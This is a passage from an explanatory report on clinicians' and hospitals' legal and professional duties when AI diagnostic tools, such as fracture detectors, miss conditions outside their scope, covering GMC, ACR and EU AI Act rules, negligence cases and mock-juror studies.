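A doctor may tell a patient that they used AI without explaining what it could not detect. For the teenager, the most useful explanation might be, "The software looks only for broken bones and a few other injuries. If the pain doesn't settle, come back." The GMC's reference to limitations comes closest to requiring such an explanation. None of the guidance requires doctors to name the conditions a tool leaves out, and a full list would be impossible.

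National law can be stricter. According to Santangelo and colleagues, a 2025 Italian law requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care. They do not think every background program needs a signed consent form. They suggest that doctors give patients the AI's estimate, its uncertainty, and their own assessment.

### Recording the reasons

In New Zealand, doctors should record the use of AI whenever it influences a clinical decision. They should also record their reasoning if they use AI outside usual practice, or if they reject its recommendation and this has significant implications for the patient. A doctor who accepts a recommendation in the usual way does not have to explain why.

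This could make following the software slightly easier than overruling it, which requires more writing. It also does little for conditions the software was not trained to recognise, where the doctor and the software may agree. The teenager's notes could read "AI: no fracture; I agree" and satisfy the guidance without showing whether anyone had looked for bone disease.

Santangelo and colleagues want doctors to document when they rely on AI as well as when they override it. If the output affects care, the record should include the software version, the relevant input and output, and the clinician's interpretation. They also warn against indiscriminate defensive note-taking. For a fracture tool, one extra line may be enough, such as "no bone lesion seen; injury fits the history". The next doctor could then see what the first one had considered, but the line would be worthless if a template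 inserted it automatically.

### Reporting incidents

British doctors have the firmest duty to report. Paragraph 73 of the GMC's *Good medical practice* requires them to report adverse incidents involving medical devices, including software, that put someone's safety at risk "or have the potential to do so", which can include near misses. Doctors who think a system may be putting patients at risk should also follow the GMC's advice on raising concerns.

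It is less clear whether this duty covers a missed condition that the tool was never meant to find. On a broad reading, the software was involved if its "NO FRACTURE" result contributed to the doctor's decision to stop looking. One could instead argue that the software worked as designed and only the doctor made a mistake, but the broad reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because other doctors may be making the same mistake with the same product. The GMC gives no example that settles the point. A doctor who learns of the tumour months later may also not remember using the software.

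The New Zealand guidance has no AI-specific reporting rule, though other safety rules may apply. The American College of Radiology says practices should periodically review complications and adverse events that may be related to AI, as part of the existing peer review in which colleagues learn from one another's cases. Peer review may suit out-of-scope misses because colleagues can discuss them without first proving that the device malfunctioned.

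### The duty in the forearm-fracture case

Anna's doctor would need to know that the fracture tool covers adult forearms and has no label for the cause of an injury. The tool is suitable for Anna and its result is correct, but the doctor would still have to assess the cues outside the X-ray, which are a reason to speak to her alone. The doctor could tell her that the software had checked only for a bone injury. The notes should record the tool's result separately from the doctor's concern that a fall is a poor explanation for the break. There would probably be no device incident to report, unless staff had treated the correct result as a reason not to ask how the injury happened.

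### The American practice parameter

The American College of Radiology (ACR) practice parameter applies to everyone who interprets or acts on AI output in medical imaging. It focuses on the "qualified end-user", a licensed practitioner who can interpret the images without the AI and is trained in the particular model, including in how to judge whether its output is valid. The ACR recommends that only people who can accurately judge the output use the technology.

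The first requirement matters most for unlisted conditions. A radiologist who can read a knee X-ray unaided may find a tumour that the software cannot name, but someone who relies on the software to read the X-ray will not. Even a radiologist who is qualified to read the whole image may not do so, as happened with the radiologists who missed the breast mass.

The definition also fits some existing uses badly. An emergency doctor who finds wrist X-rays difficult may gain more from a fracture tool than a radiologist does, yet might not count as a qualified end-user. Read strictly, the ACR's recommendation would also stop primary care staff who cannot read retinal photographs from using LumineticsCore, although the FDA permits its sale for that use. The college represents radiologists, who have a professional interest in such a rule. Even so, a clinic that uses LumineticsCore without a qualified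 reader needs another way to find the eye diseases the tool does not cover.

Qualified end-users should understand what input the model needs, what it is cleared to do and how to interpret its output. They should also know how image quality, equipment and patient characteristics can affect its performance, and how the rarity of a disease changes the meaning of a positive result.

Practices should test a model on their own data, a step the American College of Radiology calls local acceptance testing. They can do this in a separate computer environment or by releasing the model to a few users first. Local experts should agree beforehand on what counts as acceptable performance and set measures for the relevant patient groups and examination types. A hospital that treats many children could, for example, set a minimum sensitivity for elbow fractures in under-fives. Practices should draw on the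 results when deciding whether to use the model and when training its users.

This kind of test can show that a tool works badly on a group of patients the practice treats. It will not show how the tool handles unlisted diseases unless the practice adds cases of them, which the ACR does not ask it to do. A hospital could include 20 X-rays of bone tumours and infections, note what the software reports for each, and use the images to train staff. Twenty cases would be too few to give a reliable error rate, but enough to show staff what a misleading all-clear looks like.

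For each model, the practice should also document the rules for which images are sent to it, including inclusion and exclusion criteria such as whether it accepts children's images. A good rule can stop an infant's X-ray from reaching a tool cleared only for older patients, so the doctor does not have to remember the age limit.

The American College of Radiology expects users to be familiar with a model's instructions for use, which should be easily accessible from the day the model goes live. It says, for example, that a practice should not diagnose with software intended only for triage unless it has made an informed decision to do so "off-label". Each practice should also have a governance group that includes at least one qualified end-user and oversees the choice, testing and monitoring of models. The clinician who proposes a new model should not belong to the group.

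The preamble states that the practice parameter is not intended to establish a legal standard of care, and cautions against using it in litigation over clinical decisions. A practitioner may responsibly take a different course if the patient's condition, the available resources or new knowledge calls for it, and may want to record the reason. A footnote cites a 2013 Iowa Supreme Court ruling that declined to treat an earlier ACR standard as a national rule, and a concurring opinion in a 2003 Arizona case that described such standards as useful in determining a doctor's duty. Courts may therefore still consider the practice parameter despite the disclaimer.

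### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides oversight between the system's maker (the "provider") and the organisation using it (the "deployer"), which for most diagnostic tools is a hospital or clinic. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Santangelo and colleagues explain that software informing diagnostic decisions falls into this group.

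Article 14 covers the maker's part. Under the version on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable those people to

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies or unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
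- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop the system safely.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, hospitals must follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where a hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and representative for the system's intended purpose. A hospital that routinely sent infants' X-rays to a tool for older patients would have trouble meeting the duties on instructions and input data.

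The hospital must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the maker or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. It must report serious incidents immediately, first to the maker. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short for out-of-scope conditions. If doctors find a tumour eight months after a "NO FRACTURE" result, a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period may no longer have the relevant one.

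Neither article gives an employed doctor a separate duty to find what the tool missed. The hospital appoints the overseer, and national law and professional rules govern the doctor's own conduct. Oversight under Article 14 also focuses on how the system behaves, and a correct "NO FRACTURE" on an X-ray that shows a tumour is neither an anomaly nor a malfunction. The most relevant requirement is that overseers can understand the system's limitations, which should include knowing that it has no label for tumours.

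The awareness requirement may be hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on makers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A maker can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how many patients a doctor sees in an hour. The experiments on warnings also suggest that telling people about a tool's errors often does not change how they search.

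The European Commission text requires hospitals to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but only if the system is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as emergency patient triage. The rule does not cover a fracture tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

### New dates after the 2026 amendments

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to AI medical devices. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) reports that the amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later. Santangelo and colleagues note that, until the new date for medical devices, authorities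 assess whether these products conform under medical device law alone.

Products already on the market may stay outside these duties for longer.

| When the first unit of the model reached the EU market | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| On or after 2 August 2028 | Immediately |
| Before 2 August 2028, with a significant design change after that date | From the change |
| Before 2 August 2028, with no significant design change | No set date |
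| Before 2 August 2028, and intended for use by public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private hospital could buy a fracture tool in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26 if the same model was on sale before August 2028 and its design has not changed significantly. Public hospitals may face the 2030 deadline if they count as public authorities. Many tools may lose the exemption because makers often release updates, but the exemption also gives makers a reason to avoid significant changes, including ones that could make a tool safer.

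The amendments also weakened the duty to train staff. Makers and hospitals previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to help staff develop it, and the European Parliament and Council specify that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Unlike the oversight duties, this duty already applies.

The Digital Omnibus also requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where medical device law or other product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission can then limit some of the makers' duties, including those in Article 14, but not the hospital's duties in Article 26.

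The timetable and the division of duties could change again. A December 2025 Commission proposal would make medical device law the main framework for these products, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the proposal. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a Council of the European Union progress report.

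Many hospitals may need the extra time. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites an EU study in which only 26 per cent of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act's obligations. The guide, published in June, tells hospitals to prepare for August 2026, a date the amendments have since postponed. Its practical advice is still useful, especially the recommendation to start by listing every AI system in the building.

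### What falls to the hospital and the maker

| | Clinician | Hospital or practice | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Judge whether the tool suits the patient | Provide the instructions and control which images the tool receives | State the intended use and known limits |
| Testing | Take part where asked | Test on local patients | Test before sale |
| Oversight | Assess the patient and reject the output if necessary | Appoint competent people and give them authority and support | Design the tool so that people can understand and override it |
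| Problems | Report incidents, where the regulator requires it | Monitor the tool, suspend it if necessary and inform the maker | Warn users about new versions and correct defects |

The guidance differs on how responsibility is shared when something goes wrong. The GMC expects developers, employers and doctors who helped to create, test or update a technology to remain responsible for that work once the technology is in use. The American College of Radiology asks makers for clear guidance on intended use and encourages them to explain why the software has rejected an image, but it states that practices and their end-users "ultimately bear responsibility and liability" for the care that the end-users provide.

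The clinician's duties are reasonable only if the hospital and the software's maker have done their part. A doctor cannot follow an age limit that the maker never stated, or read instructions that the hospital kept in its purchasing department. Santangelo and colleagues argue that human control is meaningful only when the user has enough competence, time, information and authority, and an effective alternative to the software. They consider it unrealistic to make clinicians the only safeguard, and warn that errors can go uncaught when each party assumes that another will catch them.

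Out-of-scope conditions make that risk worse. The maker can say it never offered the tool for detecting tumours or abuse, and the hospital's acceptance test may have covered only the conditions in the label set. The doctor then has to find everything else, often during a busy shift. None of this guidance sets a minimum time for reading an image or speaking to a patient alone. The nearest equivalent is Article 26, which requires hospitals to give overseers "necessary support" but will not apply to medical devices before August 2028.

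## When missing the machine's error is negligent

A doctor who misses a condition that the software was not trained to recognise is not necessarily negligent. Courts compare the doctor with a reasonably competent colleague in the same circumstances, and competent doctors sometimes miss diagnoses. No court appears to have decided a case about such a condition, so lawyers have to reason from general negligence law, a few cases about medical software and experiments with mock jurors.

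### Breach, causation and the English tests

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it by falling below the standard of care, and caused harm as a result. In the case of the teenager with the sore knee, the doctor accepted a correct "NO FRACTURE" result and overlooked an early bone tumour. The doctor plainly owed him a duty, so the argument would be about breach and causation.

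Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains how English courts decide whether doctors breached their duty of care. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), doctors are not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The patient in that case suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or physical restraint. Accepted practice varied at the time, and the defendants won.

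*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) confirmed that a practice accepted by the profession must also have a logical and defensible basis, and that judges can reject illogical expert opinion. A child had died after a failure to insert a breathing tube. The defendants won because the decision not to insert one reflected reasonable professional judgement.

If experts in the teenager's case testified that emergency doctors routinely accept a negative fracture result without looking for anything else, that would support a defence under *Bolam*. Under *Bolitho*, the judge could still ask why a test for fractures should count as evidence that a bone has no tumour.

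The patient must prove breach and causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not. Suppose the boy loses his leg, and experts agree that prompt treatment would have saved the leg in 40 of 100 similar patients. His claim for the leg would fail even if the doctor was careless, because he would probably have lost it anyway.

### Using, declining and relying on a tool

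Berz starts with whether the doctor may use the tool at all. The tool needs regulatory approval, the patient must give informed consent if it plays a meaningful part in the diagnosis, and the doctor must still exercise judgement. Using an unapproved device is strong evidence of a breach of duty. If the tool is known to work less well for a group that includes the patient, the doctor may have to disclose this as a material risk. If nobody has tested it on that group and nobody knows of a problem, the doctor may not have to disclose the lack of testing.

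A doctor does not have to use a tool just because it beats the average doctor. Berz points out that it may not beat this particular doctor on this particular patient. A duty to use it arises only when a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, has endorsed it and doctors have enough information about its scope, data and limits. Doctors who then decline to use it need a better reason than general unease. The tool may have been unavailable, the patient may have refused, or the case may have been materially outside what the tool was designed for.

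Berz considers it reasonable, at first sight, for a doctor to rely on a result from an endorsed system. Berz gives the example of a doctor who stops investigating because software for detecting neurological tumours has failed to flag one. Doctors must still take account of the tool's instructions, professional guidance, the patient's history and other test results. Berz writes that their justification for trusting the result "diminishes" if they use the tool outside its intended scope or on complicated cases unlike those in its training data. They may also have a duty to investigate further if the possible outcome is serious or nobody can explain the result.

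"Diminishes" still allows some reliance on the result. A doctor might reasonably give a little weight to a fracture result for a child one month below the minimum age if the examination supported it. The result should get far less weight for a newborn.

Berz is mainly concerned with wrong outputs, and the teenager's result was correct, but the same reasoning applies to his case. A doctor who treats "NO FRACTURE" as evidence against a tumour is using the tool for a purpose its maker never claimed, even if the patient's age and the X-ray fall within its intended use.

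In a stress test by Pias and colleagues, research models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries in invented patients. Berz cites this finding as evidence for caution but describes the models as widely used in hospitals, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The legal argument does not depend on the figure, because it rests on what a doctor can reasonably know about a tool.

### American cases and Georgia's failed rule

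American law has the same basic elements, but juries often decide whether a doctor breached the duty, and the details vary by state. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and analysed 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software. They found little law on AI itself, and courts did not appear to distinguish it from ordinary software.

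The most relevant decision is the Alabama Supreme Court's in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*. In 2015 Joshua Sampson, aged 29, visited a heart-screening clinic a few months after his father died at 56. According to Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the clinic offered up to 31 tests for early signs of heart and blood-vessel disease. Staff entered the results into HeartWise's software, which generated a report for the doctor. Mello and Guha write that the software classified Sampson as "normal" despite a family history of congenital heart defects, and that he died weeks later.

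His widow sued the clinic, its doctors and HeartWise. The court let the claim go to trial on the allegation that the doctors should have questioned the result or reached the right decision on their own. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against HeartWise, partly because the licence left final decisions to the doctors. The case resembles an out-of-scope miss, since the doctors could have weighed the family history themselves whatever the software reported. But the court left a jury to decide whether the doctors had been negligent.

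Mello and Guha explain that patients who sue software makers face several obstacles. Courts have hesitated to apply product liability law to software, federal law blocks some state claims about FDA-cleared devices, and most states require proof that a reasonable, safer design was possible. Patients also have to identify a defect in the software, not just show that it made an error. That would be hard for the teenager, because a fracture tool with no tumour label is working as its maker intended when it misses a tumour.

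Daily Record's *Fourth Department* (2026) reports on *Burns v. Sobieraj*, a recent New York case that involved a similar miss but no AI. An expert testified that the defendant had failed to identify an abnormality on lung X-rays as possibly cancerous. The jury found no negligence, but an appeal court reversed the verdict because the trial judge should not have given the "error in judgment" instruction, which New York courts reserve for doctors who chose between acceptable options. A doctor who never noticed a tumour because the software had cleared the bone would also struggle to describe the miss as a choice.

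Georgia's House Bill 887, which would have banned clinical decisions based solely on AI and required "meaningful review" of AI outputs, died in committee, according to LegiScan's *GA HB887* (2024). An article on JD Supra wrongly states that it was enacted. In 2026 the legislature passed the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444*, which bars insurance coverage decisions based solely on AI but does not govern doctors' diagnoses.

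The failed bill would have done little for the teenager. His doctor looked at the X-ray and agreed with the software, so the decision did not rest on AI alone.

### Three missed diagnoses

The following three cases apply these principles to situations that no court appears to have decided, so they are analysis and not settled law.

Suppose a fracture tool's instructions exclude children under two, but staff run it on a ten-month-old with a swollen leg. The result is "no fracture", the doctor agrees, and the baby goes home with a fracture that a carer caused. Three weeks later he returns with a head injury.

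A court would probably ask whether the doctor knew, or should have known, about the tool's age limit. If the hospital had explained it, relying on the result would be hard to defend. Even if every colleague did the same, a judge applying *Bolitho* could find it illogical to trust a tool on patients its maker excludes. If the hospital sent infants' X-rays to the tool automatically and never gave doctors the instructions, the court would examine the hospital's own conduct. The maker could point to its warning in its defence.

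But breaking the age limit would not prove the whole claim. Fractures in babies can be very hard to see, and a competent emergency doctor might have missed this one without any software. If so, the baby's lawyers would need to show another failure, such as not asking how a child who cannot walk hurt his leg. They would also have to prove that finding the fracture would probably have led to the baby being protected before the head injury.

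The teenager's case is different because the instructions list the findings the tool detects and do not mention tumours. This omission would probably do little to excuse the doctor, since a list of injuries is no reason to rule out bone disease. The main issue would be what a competent emergency doctor would have seen on the film, or would have done about the pain if the film looked normal.

The doctor would have a stronger defence if the maker said nothing about patient groups. If the maker states no age range and the tool works badly on infants, a doctor may have no reason to expect trouble. Mello and Guha note that uneven performance across groups makes it hard to prove that a doctor should have distrusted a result. In such a case, the claim against the maker would be stronger. In *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from the Society of American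 Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues write that makers could be liable if they fail to warn doctors of a tool's limited scope.

The defendant might argue that nobody could have foreseen the miss. Berz answers that the court considers whether the kind of error, such as a misdiagnosis, was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened. A remote possibility of error is not enough, but patients can rely on data showing repeated failures of the same kind. Such data rarely exist for diseases outside a tool's scope, because hospitals and registries mostly count errors on the conditions it covers.

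In Anna's case, the fracture tool correctly marks the break in her forearm, and the doctor never asks about violence. If her partner later injured her more seriously, the software's accuracy would hardly matter to her claim. A court would probably ask whether a competent doctor who knew about her earlier injuries, the type of fracture and her partner's behaviour would have spoken to her alone.

Many clinicians do not ask, which could support a defence under *Bolam*. Anna's lawyers could answer under *Bolitho* that asking costs little and the possible harm is grave. Courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the burden of a precaution and the social value of the conduct. An American judge, Learned Hand, expressed part of this as a formula, in which a precaution is required if

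B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a private conversation takes staff time worth £20 and that one such conversation in 100 prevents an injury that costs £20,000. The expected saving is £200, ten times the cost. English courts use these factors as a guide to judgement and do not calculate the answer, but the comparison would favour Anna. So would any clinical guideline that recommended asking, because doctors who depart from guidance generally have to explain why.

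Anna's greatest difficulty would be causation. Even if she proved that the doctor should have asked about abuse, she would still have to show that she would probably have disclosed it, and that the help she then received would probably have prevented the later injury. The defence could also argue that the partner's crime, not the doctor's failure to ask, caused the harm.

### When the records are missing

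A patient may need evidence that only the hospital or the software's maker holds. The teenager's lawyers, for example, might want to know whether the doctor opened the software's result before reading the film, and whether the screen displayed a warning. In the Budapest study of routine use, nobody recorded when radiologists opened the result.

English courts can draw an adverse inference, which means counting missing evidence against the party that should have kept it. Berz discusses two examples. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had not taken compulsory noise measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, the court refused to draw the inference the patient wanted from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it.

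By analogy, a court would ask whether the hospital had a duty to preserve the AI's output and whether that duty was meant to protect this kind of evidence. The EU's log-keeping rule would strengthen the case for such a duty, but it does not yet apply to medical devices and does not bind British hospitals as such. An English patient would have to rely mainly on the ordinary duty to keep medical records. Even if the court drew an inference from the hospital's failure to keep the output, this would not formally reverse the burden of proof.

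Berz doubts that patients could often use a related doctrine, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself. Even a well-tested tool makes some errors, and several parties share control of it.

Fear of liability may discourage doctors from keeping good records. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten doctors, all of whom worried that uncritical reliance on AI could amount to negligence. One also worried about how documenting whether they accepted or rejected AI advice might affect liability. But under Berz's approach, leaving the reasoning out of the record could also count against the doctor.

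In Anna's case the AI log would show only a correct result, so the doctor's own notes would matter more.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who used AI

Since few cases reach a verdict, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who had missed either bleeding in the brain or an abnormality in the chest.

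| What participants learned about the AI | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| It also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It also missed the bleed, and participants knew its false omission rate | About 33% |
| It found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of an AI's negative results that are wrong. Participants who learned this rate became more lenient towards the radiologist, apparently because it reminded them that AI makes mistakes.

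The closest comparison for the teenager's doctor is the radiologist whose AI also missed the bleed. But that AI was supposed to detect bleeding, while a fracture tool is not designed to detect tumours. Jurors who understood this difference might judge the doctor more harshly, because the tool's result gave the doctor no reason to rule out a tumour. Jurors might also be misled by the tool's false omission rate for fractures, which does not measure how often a cleared bone has a tumour.

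In a later study by the same group, Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Nearly 75 per cent found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's alert, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the alert.

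Hospitals may therefore have a legal reason to require a first reading without AI, even though experiments have not consistently shown that this makes radiologists more accurate. Such a reading might not help with unlisted conditions either. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double reading reduces liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared lay people with doctors. The comparison matters in countries such as Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

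| Doctor's decision | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give standard care | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give standard care | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give non-standard care | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give non-standard care | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as "60.07", evidently a misprint.)

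All three groups gave their lowest average rating to doctors who rejected AI advice to follow standard care. When the AI recommended non-standard care, doctors who accepted the advice and those who rejected it received similar ratings. These results concern treatment and date from 2023 and 2024, but they suggest that doctors may feel legal pressure to agree with AI. Doctors can still look for unlisted conditions without rejecting the software's result, for example by accepting "NO FRACTURE" and ordering a further scan for the unexplained pain.

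*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) tested where people shift blame when the law cannot place it on software. In the experiment, 199 American participants divided fault in non-medical cases, such as one involving a harmful AI weight-loss plan. About a third assigned some fault to the AI. After learning that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, they often moved that blame to the victim and the person who had used the AI. If jurors treated a medical case the same way, some of the blame they would have placed on a fracture tool might fall on the doctor or even the patient.

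All these participants read short descriptions online, without hearing live witnesses or debating a verdict. The findings are also less relevant to England, where judges decide clinical negligence claims.

### Who should answer for the miss

One view is that the clinician should be responsible for a missed condition because nobody else sees the whole patient. The maker of a fracture tool never meets Anna, and hospital managers do not hear her partner answering for her. In their SAGES white paper, Hashimoto and colleagues call the surgeon the final decision-maker, and note that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty software or guidelines. JD Supra reports that 2024 guidance from the American medical boards' federation likewise calls the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI. Doctors would also have less reason to examine the patient if they could avoid liability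 by pointing to a clear result.

Critics accept that doctors make the decision but doubt that they can reliably catch what the software misses. Experiments show that even experienced radiologists can follow wrong advice or overlook a large abnormality while searching for something else. Nazem (2026), in *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, writes that AI should not "transfer new risks onto the doctors expected to use it". The article is on the website of the Medical and Dental Defence Union of Scotland, which indemnifies doctors and so has an interest in limiting their liability. Its main example is AI-written discharge summaries, but a doctor who signs off an AI fracture result is in a similar position.

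Time pressure strengthens this objection. In July 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations wrote to the medical boards' federation about AI systems that renew prescriptions. They warned that pressure to approve outputs quickly can make a doctor's supervision a formality. They also criticised contracts that protect AI vendors, and asked for records showing what the AI recommended and how the clinician responded. But they still wanted a licensed clinician who has properly reviewed the patient to be responsible for diagnosis and treatment, and did not ask the boards to excuse doctors.

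Defenders of clinician responsibility can reply that negligence law already allows for human limits. If most competent doctors would have missed the teenager's tumour, his doctor did not breach the duty. Doctors also had a duty to look for tumours before hospitals bought fracture-detection software, so the software did not create it.

That reply protects the doctor but may leave the patient without compensation. Suppose a hospital installs a fracture tool and shortens the time for each X-ray, and most competent doctors then start to miss tumours they would once have found. Under a test based on what competent doctors do, perhaps no individual doctor would be negligent, even though the hospital's decisions caused the misses. This is a strong reason to examine the hospital's conduct separately. Hashimoto and colleagues argue that hospitals should check that a tool suits their patients, train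 staff, monitor results and withdraw tools that perform badly, and that failing to do so can be negligent. Shao, Scheideman and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, also expect hospitals to share liability if they introduce untested tools or train staff poorly.

Makers can prevent some misses more easily than doctors can. Hashimoto and colleagues want makers to build in limits on which patients a tool accepts. Their example is software trained on Crohn's disease that a doctor mistakenly uses for ulcerative colitis, a similar bowel disease. A block on infants' X-rays would likewise protect babies even when the doctor is busy. Such limits would not help the teenager, whose age and X-ray were within the tool's scope, or Anna, because the software cannot detect a threatening partner.

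Shao and colleagues suggest automatically approving high-confidence recommendations, logging them for later audit, and sending uncertain or novel cases to a clinician. This would save time, but both patients' results could be correct and high-confidence, so a clinician might never see their X-rays.

Contracts may decide who pays before any court does. Lawyers writing for Hogan Lovells, in HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, cite *Sampson* as evidence that a licence leaving diagnosis to the clinic can protect the developer. Mello and Guha see an opportunity for hospitals to negotiate, because many developers are competing for their business. A hospital could require the developer to pay for errors in the output, while accepting responsibility for poor deployment itself. These terms might not cover the teenager's case, since the output was correct and the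 hospital may have used the tool as instructed. A better contract would also require the developer to disclose which serious conditions commonly appear on the same images but have no label.

Placing more liability on doctors would not necessarily make them use AI more carefully. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents an economic model in which doctors facing moderate liability use AI too little because they fear being sued. Under heavy liability, makers respond by investing in accuracy, and doctors may then use AI too much. These results depend on the economic model's assumptions. More accurate fracture detection, for example, could lead doctors to rely more on a tool that is no better than before at finding tumours.

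The fairest division of responsibility probably depends on who could have prevented the particular miss. Anna's doctor would then be responsible for ignoring clear signs of abuse, but not for a hospital policy that made a private conversation impossible.

When nobody can fairly trace the harm to one party, Berz suggests considering liability in proportion to each party's contribution, or a compensation scheme that does not require proof of fault. Either would probably need legislation. Under a no-fault scheme, the teenager would not have to prove that his doctor was careless, but he would still have to find out that the tumour was visible on the first X-ray.
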